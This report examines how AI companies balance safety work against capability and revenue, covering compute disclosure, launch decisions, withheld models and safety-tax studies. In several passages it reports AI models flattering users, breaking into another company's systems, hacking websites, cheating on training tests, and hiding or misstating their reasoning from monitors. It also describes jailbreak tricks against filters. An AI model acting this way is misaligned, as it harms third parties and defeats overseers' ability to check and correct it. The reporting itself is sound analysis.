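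Safety's share of research compute can rise without any increase in safety research. Dean and Larsen also show what a disclosure might look like under pacing. Capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent (here they count the customer use that feeds into training as capability research). Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, which takes 51 percent of the total. If other research stayed at 4 percent of compute, its share of research compute would rise from about 6 percent to 4/24, or 17 percent. That would be a real change in the company's priorities, but the safety researchers would have no more compute than before.

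### How a company could report its compute

Dean and Larsen's method begins with a record of every job that runs on the company's chips. For a research job, the company would record who owns it, what type of chip it uses and when, and which code and data it involves. The entry would also link to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started, because an agent working on a safety project might launch a training run that belongs in a different category.

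The company would keep similar records when a model answers customers or its own staff, including whether customer data later goes into training. For customers whose agreements say the company retains none of their data, the record would leave out the text of the conversation, so an auditor would have less to check.

The second step is to add everything up and sort it. Different chips do different amounts of work in an hour, so the company would convert them into a common unit, such as the equivalent of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. People and AI systems would then classify the jobs as capability work or other work. The company would also estimate its idle compute, which includes spare chips, machines that are down and new equipment not yet in use.

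Next, the company would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. A regular schedule would help with the problem of unusual weeks, since the company couldn't wait for a flattering one. Each report would explain the method, give an estimated error rate and list the discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research.

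Projects that use more compute would be more likely to enter the sample. In the example with the relabeled research, 12.8 of the 16.8 points in the safety category are capability research, so about 23 of 30 sampled projects would be mislabeled. Even if mislabeled work made up only 5 percent of the category, a sample of 30 would have about a 79 percent chance of including some. Someone would still have to recognize it from the company's own description.

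Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want misreporting to have consequences. They suggest first putting the figures in the safety framework that large developers must publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Later the figures could move into financial disclosures or a new regulation, with real liability for false reports. They expect that liability to make chief executives and boards, who wouldn't want to sign something false, check the numbers more carefully.

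### How the numbers could still be wrong

Executives could lie in these reports, or staff could hide work from the executives. Dean and Larsen also worry about distortions without explicit deception. When a number becomes a target, people adjust their behavior to improve it (Goodhart's law). For example, a research manager whose project would exceed a limit on capability compute has a reason to emphasize its safety benefits. If the project is classified based on the manager's description, it may end up in the wrong category.

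A company could also do capability research on compute that its records don't cover. Suppose the example company moved half of its capability research to another firm's chips, left those chips out of its report, and shut down the chips it had used for that work. Its research total would fall from 68 to 36, and its safety share would rise from 5.9 percent to 11.1 percent, even though every remaining job was labeled correctly. Dean and Larsen therefore recommend that companies state explicitly that they aren't using outside compute this way or misclassifying capability work.

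They don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. They believe additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under strong pressure. That might be good enough to check whether capability research has fallen from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent, but it would be much less useful for measuring safety research. If the error is 6 percent of all compute, it is larger than the 4 percent that the example company devotes to other research.

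Outside auditors also need permission to publish what they find. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and to have them monitor figures such as its compute allocation. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It could object to publishing a detailed account of how it uses its research compute for the same reason.

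## What happens when safety work would delay or change a product?

Suppose testers find a serious flaw in a model a week before launch, the fix would take a month, and a rival has just released something better. What the company does next depends partly on whether the testers have any say over the launch. How it divides its chips between safety and capability work shows little about what it would do.

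### Where safety staff work

Some safety researchers work in a separate research group, where they have no launch date to meet and can study problems that will matter for models several years away. OpenAI's Superalignment team worked this way. But such a group depends on others for compute, and that team reportedly never received close to the 20 percent of compute OpenAI had promised. It also depends on others to use its results, because a new method doesn't make a product safer until the people who train the product adopt the method.

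Other safety staff work inside the teams that train models and build products. They hear about problems early and know which fixes are practical. But they share a deadline, and often a manager, with the colleagues whose work they may need to delay. They also have little time for research that would help only later models.

A company can also have a central body review every major release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, reviews test results and recommends safeguards. Reviewers who aren't building the product have less reason to excuse its faults, and they can apply one standard across the company. But they usually see a model late in its development, and they rely on tests that other people designed and ran.

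Large developers tend to combine these arrangements. xAI, the developer of Grok, may be an exception. Zvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Elon Musk said xAI had no safety department because everyone there was responsible for safety. Zvi, a blogger who follows the industry closely, thinks a company needs such a department, though he agrees that capabilities staff should share the responsibility. Without people whose main job is safety, a company's staff can all put off safety work until after the launch.

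### Getting a safety measure into Gemini

Rohin Shah leads the AGI Safety and Alignment team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his team mostly knows which safety measures it wants, and that the harder job is getting them into Gemini, Google's main family of models.

Google has to produce a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that meets perhaps 100 requirements. Among other things, Gemini should follow instructions, answer quickly, speak many languages and behave safely. Shah says a change meant to improve one of these can affect others in unexpected ways.

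Suppose, for illustration, that a safety change has a 1 percent chance of damaging each of 100 requirements, and that these chances are independent. The probability that it damages none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so nearly two out of three such changes would damage at least one. This helps explain why Shah's team has to check each change against much more than safety, and why it can make only a few changes at a time.

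Because of this, Shah now wants to hire more software engineers who will get an obviously useful measure working, and fewer researchers who want to find the ideal approach and write a paper about it. Filters are attractive for the same reason. They run outside the model, so engineers can update them for a specific problem without changing the weights, though Shah cautions that they can't solve every problem.

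He advises outsiders to think of the companies as apathetic rather than adversarial. He says they do care, noting that DeepMind has long paid for an AGI safety team it didn't need to have. But everyone is busy, so a proposal has a better chance if it explains exactly what to do and why doing it won't hurt anything else the company wants.

Some outside research does influence people at AI companies. Shah's main example is the nonprofit Redwood Research's work on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. One approach is to have a weaker but more trusted model check the first model's work. DeepMind already planned to monitor its models, but Shah says Redwood's research influenced how he thinks about testing whether the monitoring works.

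Shah has some reason to describe his employer kindly, but "apathetic" isn't a flattering word, and the difficulty he describes would exist even at a company where everyone meant well. The same difficulty can keep a safety measure out of a product without any executive choosing revenue over safety. If a new measure makes Gemini a little slower or weakens it in one language, the engineers may send the measure back for more work and launch without it, and an outsider would see no dispute.

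### From training run to launch

OpenAI has published a lot about how it prepared GPT-6 Astra for release in September 2026, so the model is a useful example of how a release works and who can object during the process.

**Training.** Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training rewards the attempts that score well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system for monitoring this training. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that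 the alarm is false.

This gives staff on duty real power and makes pausing the default when they are unsure. The research team, whose work is at stake, takes part in the decision. OpenAI did not name anyone who could order the work to resume over the other teams' objections.

In dangerous-capability tests, testers compare the model with thresholds the company set in advance. OpenAI keeps its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

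Testers object by reporting that a model has crossed a threshold, or that they can't rule out that it has. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs the evidence, and the company's leaders can disagree with its advice. OpenAI also said it would ask government agencies and outside safety organizations to test Astra, but it did not say that any of them could block the release.

Google DeepMind tests for more everyday harms too, such as whether a model will help someone write a suicide note. Shah says the company runs these tests before any launch and won't release a model if the results are bad enough. He puts less weight on testing for dangerous capabilities before each release, because he thinks capability grows smoothly enough to forecast. A model's willingness to misbehave is harder to predict, since a small change in post-training can change it a lot.

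The company writes a safety report covering its tests, its safeguards and the remaining risks. The staff who write it can push for franker wording or point out that the evidence is thin, but their managers can presumably overrule them. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) of Astra on September 3, the day the model launched and two days after a shorter update. A report published at launch can inform customers, but it comes too late for outsiders to argue for a delay.

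Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone he chooses, decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model. The Safety Advisory Group only advises, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. A safety researcher who objects therefore has to persuade an executive who is also responsible for revenue, or else get the objection to the board.

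Engineers build safeguards while testing continues, and the decision to release a model may depend on them. OpenAI gave Astra extra training in refusing requests for help with hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of attempts to trick it into helping, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in 12.

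People who want to sell the product can also object to safety checks, because every false alarm gives a product manager a reason to ask for a looser filter. OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

A company can release a model in stages. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a smaller group of testers. Once a model is in use, customers can complain or leave, and the company can still restrict or withdraw it.

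### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had thought the new version's behavior felt "slightly off". But the automated tests looked good, as did the A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) reports that these results persuaded OpenAI to launch.

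Soon after OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed harmful ideas, a behavior known as sycophancy. OpenAI restored the earlier version within days, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a few days of bad advice could reach many people.

OpenAI later explained that none of its testers had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, but the company had no test for it that counted in launch decisions. Managers had to weigh a few experts' unease against encouraging test results and metrics. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting these results over the experts.

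The A/B test results were also misleading because people often enjoy flattery, so the flaw itself probably improved the results. The same problem applies to other products. A company that sells subscriptions has good reason to track whether users like its answers, but that doesn't measure whether the answers are good for them.

OpenAI changed its release process afterwards. It said it would treat problems with deception, reliability, personality and hallucination (when a model makes things up) as possible reasons to block a launch. Franzen reported that it also acknowledged that numbers alone aren't always the best way to judge a model. Under the new rules, the testers' doubts might have been enough to delay the update.

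A few months later, OpenAI was more cautious with a model it could not withdraw once people had downloaded it. In July 2025 it indefinitely delayed this planned open-weight model for more safety work. The delay gave competitors an opening, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released its large Kimi K2 model only hours before the announcement, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released its model that August, less than a month after announcing the delay.

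### The pause before Astra

OpenAI accepted a larger disruption to its work after an incident in July 2026. During an internal test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (MacRumors, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

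OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On August 7 the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. It stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, meant for future versions of Astra, until August 28.

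Astra's hacking ability was therefore only part of the reason for the slowdown. Another part was the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to act, since few companies could carry on as usual after their software had broken into another firm.

But OpenAI also faced commercial pressure not to pause. Days before it described the pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the disagreement could put them on different release schedules. About a week after Astra launched, demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being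 responsible*, 2026).

OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give an amount. It estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. A company with 120 chips would therefore have about 100 for the work itself and need the other 20 to monitor it. This alignment tax lasts for as long as the company keeps monitoring, whereas the pause was a one-time loss.

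Safety research may have suffered less from the slowdown than other work. OpenAI had to move many research jobs to more secure systems before they could restart, and it moved safety and alignment jobs first. Chips and engineers' time were scarce during those weeks, so going first gave safety work some advantage.

The results on OpenAI's own tests were encouraging. One test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gives a model a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of cases, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong, and a model that passes can still misbehave in some new way.

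Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model because of its hacking ability. The delay is good evidence that OpenAI will accept several weeks of waiting and a lasting increase in costs. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up a valuable model altogether, because the company said during the pause that it would eventually release Astra.

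The pause is also relevant to Shah's view that people in the AI safety community put too much emphasis on testing before release. OpenAI changed its security rules and release plans because of evaluations it ran on Astra over a few days in August. The company apparently wasn't ready for a model this capable when the results came in, and better forecasting might have given it more time to prepare.

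### The successor that didn't meet the bar

On September 28, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI said it was delaying an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorized behavior.

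Persistence can be both a selling point and a danger in an AI agent. A customer who asks an agent to fix a program wants it to keep trying after the first attempt fails. But a persistent agent that runs into a security restriction may look for a way around it. Training the model to give up more easily would reduce the danger but probably also make the model less useful.

This is a clearer case of staff stopping a launch than the first Astra delay, because OpenAI attributed the decision to its own researchers' concerns. Politics may have made it easier for the researchers to stop the launch, since the announcement came one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when their companies were under pressure to show they took safety seriously.

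### Models that customers never get

A company can also keep a model for its own use. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to selected companies, including Apple, because the model can both find security flaws and exploit them. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described two more models, called Model 1 and Model 2, that it didn't plan to release widely.

Model 1 was broadly similar to existing Mythos models, while Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. But on a broader index of AI capability, Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of normal progress. Zvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to give it the general skills that customers want.

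He suggests that Anthropic may have kept it internal because it was too specialized to sell, too dangerous to release, or likely to help other developers catch up. Anthropic gave up very little if it was too specialized, but may have given up a lot of revenue for safety if it was too dangerous. Keeping it from other developers would serve both safety and Anthropic's competitive position, so the decision isn't a clear case of the company choosing safety over revenue.

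A company can also benefit from a model it doesn't release. If Model 2 helps Anthropic's researchers work faster, it gives Anthropic a capability advantage that rivals can't buy.

Keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the danger either, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Anthropic had a similar problem. Zvi notes that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic didn't notice until the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests.

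The risk report is a partial check on models that customers never see. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can ask for an outside review of the report but had not done so. Zvi thinks it should at least ask for one next time.

By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were each divided internally over which models to withhold from release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than those on the market, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

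The sources described two technical problems. The first is that stronger models are better at cheating on the tests that reinforcement learning rewards them for passing, including by getting around safety restrictions. The second is that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people checking.

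Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix these problems, others wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous, and people with serious worries may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Even so, two dozen sources is a lot, and neither company denied the problem in its reply.

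An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither company had announced a final decision about the models in dispute.

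One compromise is to keep the strongest models internal and sell narrower products based on them, such as tools for science or business. Unreleased models can already do valuable work. An Anthropic mathematician used one to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Companies could recover some of their training costs this way. They would still need strong safeguards for internal use, and a safety review that happens only before a public launch would not cover these models. That gap makes OpenAI's decision in August to monitor training as well as released products easier to understand.

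### Researchers who are hard to replace

Staff can influence these decisions even without formal power, because the best AI researchers are scarce. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition between employers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. A company that ignores such researchers may lose them to a rival. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep their top talent.

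Delaying a launch can make commercial sense if it keeps the people who would build the next model, because losing them may cost the company more than the delay.

The best-documented examples of employees' influence concern politics. After some researchers publicly attacked a political group that supports the AI industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped his plan to give it another $25 million. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees say they helped move the company away from resisting regulation.

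OpenAI says its policy positions depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Executives had other reasons to change course, including a political backlash against AI and closer scrutiny after the safety incidents. It's hard to say how much the employees added to these pressures, but Brockman's decision about the donation fits their account well.

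Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a clash with senior officials earlier in 2026. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition to slow frontier development.

This kind of influence is greatest for people the company can't easily replace, many of whom work on capabilities. A tester or safety report writer may understand a model's dangers better but have less bargaining power. A star researcher who wants faster releases can also threaten to leave. Employers still decide how much dissent they will accept. OpenAI fired three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

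Researchers may also lose some of this power as AI takes over more of their work. Anthropic's test of whether models can substitute for its researchers partly measures how much the company still needs them. If a model could do most of their work, a threat to resign over a launch would worry executives less.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major product launches, 12 in all, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years, and on October 3, 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that the company's culture was "broken".

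Robinson argued that AI companies aren't nearly careful enough, and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He wanted frontier companies to work with something like the rigor of a nuclear power plant. He didn't think another written rule would solve the problem.

He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are getting bigger as AI becomes more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example.

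OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, users found the problem, and the company improved its tests. This trial and error worked tolerably because OpenAI could restore the old version in a few days. It works much less well for a break-in at another company, which nobody can undo.

OpenAI found Astra's hacking ability before release and delayed the release while it built stronger safeguards, which is closer to what Robinson wants. But many of those safeguards were a response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had not applied the protections it already had on its public products to the internal test where the break-in happened, and it said in September that they would have prevented it.

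OpenAI answered Robinson by saying that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. Its actions in August support that, but they don't settle the disagreement, because Robinson complained that the company strengthens its practices after something goes wrong. He thinks this will be too late with more capable models.

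## Do safety methods make models less capable or more capable?

Anthropic's misuse filters run alongside Claude, so they can't make the model worse at mathematics, but they use compute on every request and sometimes block a harmless question. Safety training can take ten minutes and require no extra compute once the model is in use, yet leave the model much worse at mathematics. Other safety research changes no existing model but gives engineers an idea for making the next one more capable.

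The same safety method can have both an alignment tax, meaning lower test scores or higher running costs, and a capability externality, meaning that it speeds up later work. A claim that safety reduces or improves capability could be about either effect.

### What it costs to run a misuse filter

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of the downsides of Constitutional Classifiers, its filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of allowed and forbidden subjects, which allows explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example conversations about both kinds of subject. The researchers translated, reworded and disguised these conversations, then used them to train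 two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

The first prototype was very hard to fool, but it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial chatbot. For the next version, the researchers added many more kinds of harmless content and used a smaller model as the classifier. In automated tests about chemical weapons, the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving a forbidden answer) fell from 86 percent to less than 5 percent. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7 percent.

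The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it means about 19 extra refusals, an increase Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so chemists would see more of these refusals than most customers. The extra compute was a more serious expense, since chips that could produce 1,237 unguarded answers could produce only about 1,000 guarded ones.

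A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described attackers who split a dangerous request into innocent-looking pieces, or had Claude refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". The paper first introduced a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. It catches more of these tricks, but it was 50 percent more expensive to run than the earlier pair of classifiers.

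To reduce the computation needed, the researchers had a classifier that uses little compute screen all traffic and pass only about a tenth of it to one that uses more. Then they replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. They calculated that a probe on one open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word). Even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

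| System | Compute overhead, compared with the earlier design | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, two classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

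If the earlier design added 23.7 percent to the compute needed for each answer, 3.5 percent of that increase would be about 0.8 percent. This is consistent with the estimate of roughly 1 percent in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

The fall in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company reported an 87 percent drop, from the original rate of 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues' version of the earlier design refused only 0.073 percent of traffic. The final system's rate was about a third lower than that, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final system. The final system's vulnerability rate is also imprecise because it is based on one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

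The saving in compute is far too large for such details to matter. Some of it came from newer classifier models and ordinary engineering. The probes build on Anthropic's interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, so in this case safety research helped reduce the compute that safeguards need.

OpenAI's new training monitor costs about as much, relative to the work it checks, as Anthropic's filters did in 2025. Its cost may fall as theirs did, although monitoring an agent's work for hours is probably harder than checking answers about weapons.

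### How safety training can damage reasoning

Some of the largest measured losses come from reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Learning to reason had raised the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests from 40.8 to 63.4 percent, but had also raised its rate of harmful answers to dangerous questions from 17 to 60 percent.

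The researchers then trained the model to refuse, using 1,000 dangerous questions. Training on short refusals with almost no reasoning took about ten minutes on eight chips. Harmful answers fell below 1 percent, but the reasoning score fell to 32.5 percent, lower than before the model had learned to reason. Training on refusals with longer reasoning lowered the score less, to 56.3 percent, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31 percent of the dangerous questions.

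Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that such losses come from training a model on text that doesn't resemble its own. They had a smaller model put the same short refusals into its own words, then trained it on the new versions. Its reasoning score fell from 57.8 to 48.7 percent, compared with a fall to 18.5 percent when it was trained on the original refusals. Its score on the safety tests was slightly lower with the reworded refusals, at 96.3 percent instead of 99.5. They also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively, so a thousand may be far more than it needs.

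Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, went further by training safety and reasoning together. They rewarded the model for recognizing dangerous requests, and also for solving mathematics and coding problems. Each training step moves the model's weights a little in some direction. Let *s* be the move that training for safety calls for, and *r* the move that training for reasoning calls for. When the two conflict, the method removes the part of *s* that works against *r*:

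s′ = s − (s·r / r·r) r, whenever s·r < 0

Suppose a model had only two weights, with a reasoning move r = (1, 0) and a safety move s = (−1, 2). The safety move would undo the reasoning move on the first weight and change the second weight, which doesn't matter for reasoning. The formula gives s′ = (0, 2), which keeps only the change to the second weight. The protection is exact only for very small steps, so some loss of reasoning ability can still build up over a long training run.

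| Study | Parameters | Safety training | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Short refusals | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Refusals with longer reasoning | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short refusals | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | The same refusals, reworded by the model | 57.8 | 48.7 |
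| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | Safety and reasoning together | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | Safety and reasoning together | 73.4 | 73.8 |

The studies used different tests, so the scores are comparable only within each study. Sun and colleagues' average, which also includes a test of general knowledge, barely changed, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent. The larger model's average rose by half a point, which is less than it would rise if the model solved one more problem on the 30-problem mathematics exam included in the average.

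The method also made the smaller model too cautious. The version whose safety scores match the main results refused 48 percent of harmless requests, many of which looked dangerous, compared with 5 percent for the original model. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22 percent but made the model slightly less safe. Much of the loss in usefulness had shifted from weaker reasoning to unnecessary refusals, which reasoning tests don't measure.

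Researchers disagree about whether safety methods must make models less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines this loss of capability, called the safety tax, as inevitable and notes that known remedies still leave a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must suffer. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the tax as partly recoverable and sometimes negative, meaning that capability improves.

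The experiments support the more optimistic view of the large losses, since rewording the refusals alone reduced one loss from 39 points to 9. A loss of a point or two is harder to rule out. The experiments are also weak evidence about frontier models, because most of them add safety to a small model as a last step. A company that trains its own model can start much earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested adding synthetic text to pretraining to improve the model's later behavior, and found only a marginal effect on general capabilities. It also argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety method if it is simple to add and causes little loss of capability.

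### A small model that people preferred to a large one

The best-known example of safety research making a model more capable is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its earlier model, GPT-3, had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is different from learning to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to close this gap with help from about 40 contractors.

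The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked the model's answers to another 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-3 to produce answers the second model rated highly.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. InstructGPT was also more truthful. On tasks that called for using only information in the prompt, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

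For the largest model, the extra training added less than 2 percent to the compute used to train GPT-3. Imitating the contractors' answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that performs a million billion operations per second.) These figures leave out the contractors' pay and the compute used to train the model that predicted their rankings.

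*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that GPT-3 would have needed more than 130 times as much training compute to match the improvement from human feedback on three benchmarks. The estimate is based on the small InstructGPT model beating a model about 135 times its size. But the same analysis found little or no improvement on other language tests. Human feedback made the model much better at using what it already knew to help someone, but taught it few new facts or skills.

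InstructGPT also had an alignment tax, in that it did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and on translation from French to English. OpenAI greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT was more capable by its users' standards but slightly less capable on some academic tests.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022, with methods similar to those it used for InstructGPT. Training on human feedback was standard practice across the industry by the end of 2023, so a company no longer gains an edge over its rivals just by using it. Learning to please people may also teach a model to flatter them, as happened with GPT-4o in 2025.

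### Rewarding good steps and readable answers

Human feedback works poorly when the rater can't tell whether an answer is right. One approach is to check the model's reasoning one step at a time. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who would soon lead the company's Superalignment team, were co-authors.

"Let's Verify Step by Step," a 2023 OpenAI paper, compared two models that score solutions to mathematics problems. One was trained on about 800,000 labels that paid workers gave to individual steps, and the other only on whether the final answer was correct. Each model then chose the best of many solutions to each problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, and the other for 72.4 percent. The paper describes this as a negative alignment tax, because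 rewarding reasoning that people approve of is arguably safer and also gave better results.

The gain from step-by-step rewards turned out to matter less than it seemed in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried them while developing its R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025, but gave up on them. R1 learned mostly from simple rules that checked its final answers. Rewarding a model's reasoning can also backfire as a safety method. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it often learned to hide those plans and kept cheating.

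Another approach is to train a model to write answers that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A strong model solved grade-school math problems, and a much weaker model judged whether the solutions were correct. The researchers also trained the strong model to write convincing wrong solutions, so that the weaker model would learn to spot them.

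Rewarding the strong model only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people to check. Training it to convince a weaker model made them easier to check, but improved accuracy less than training on correctness alone. So this safety method makes the model less capable in the short run than it could have been, although a company might accept that for work where an undetected mistake is expensive.

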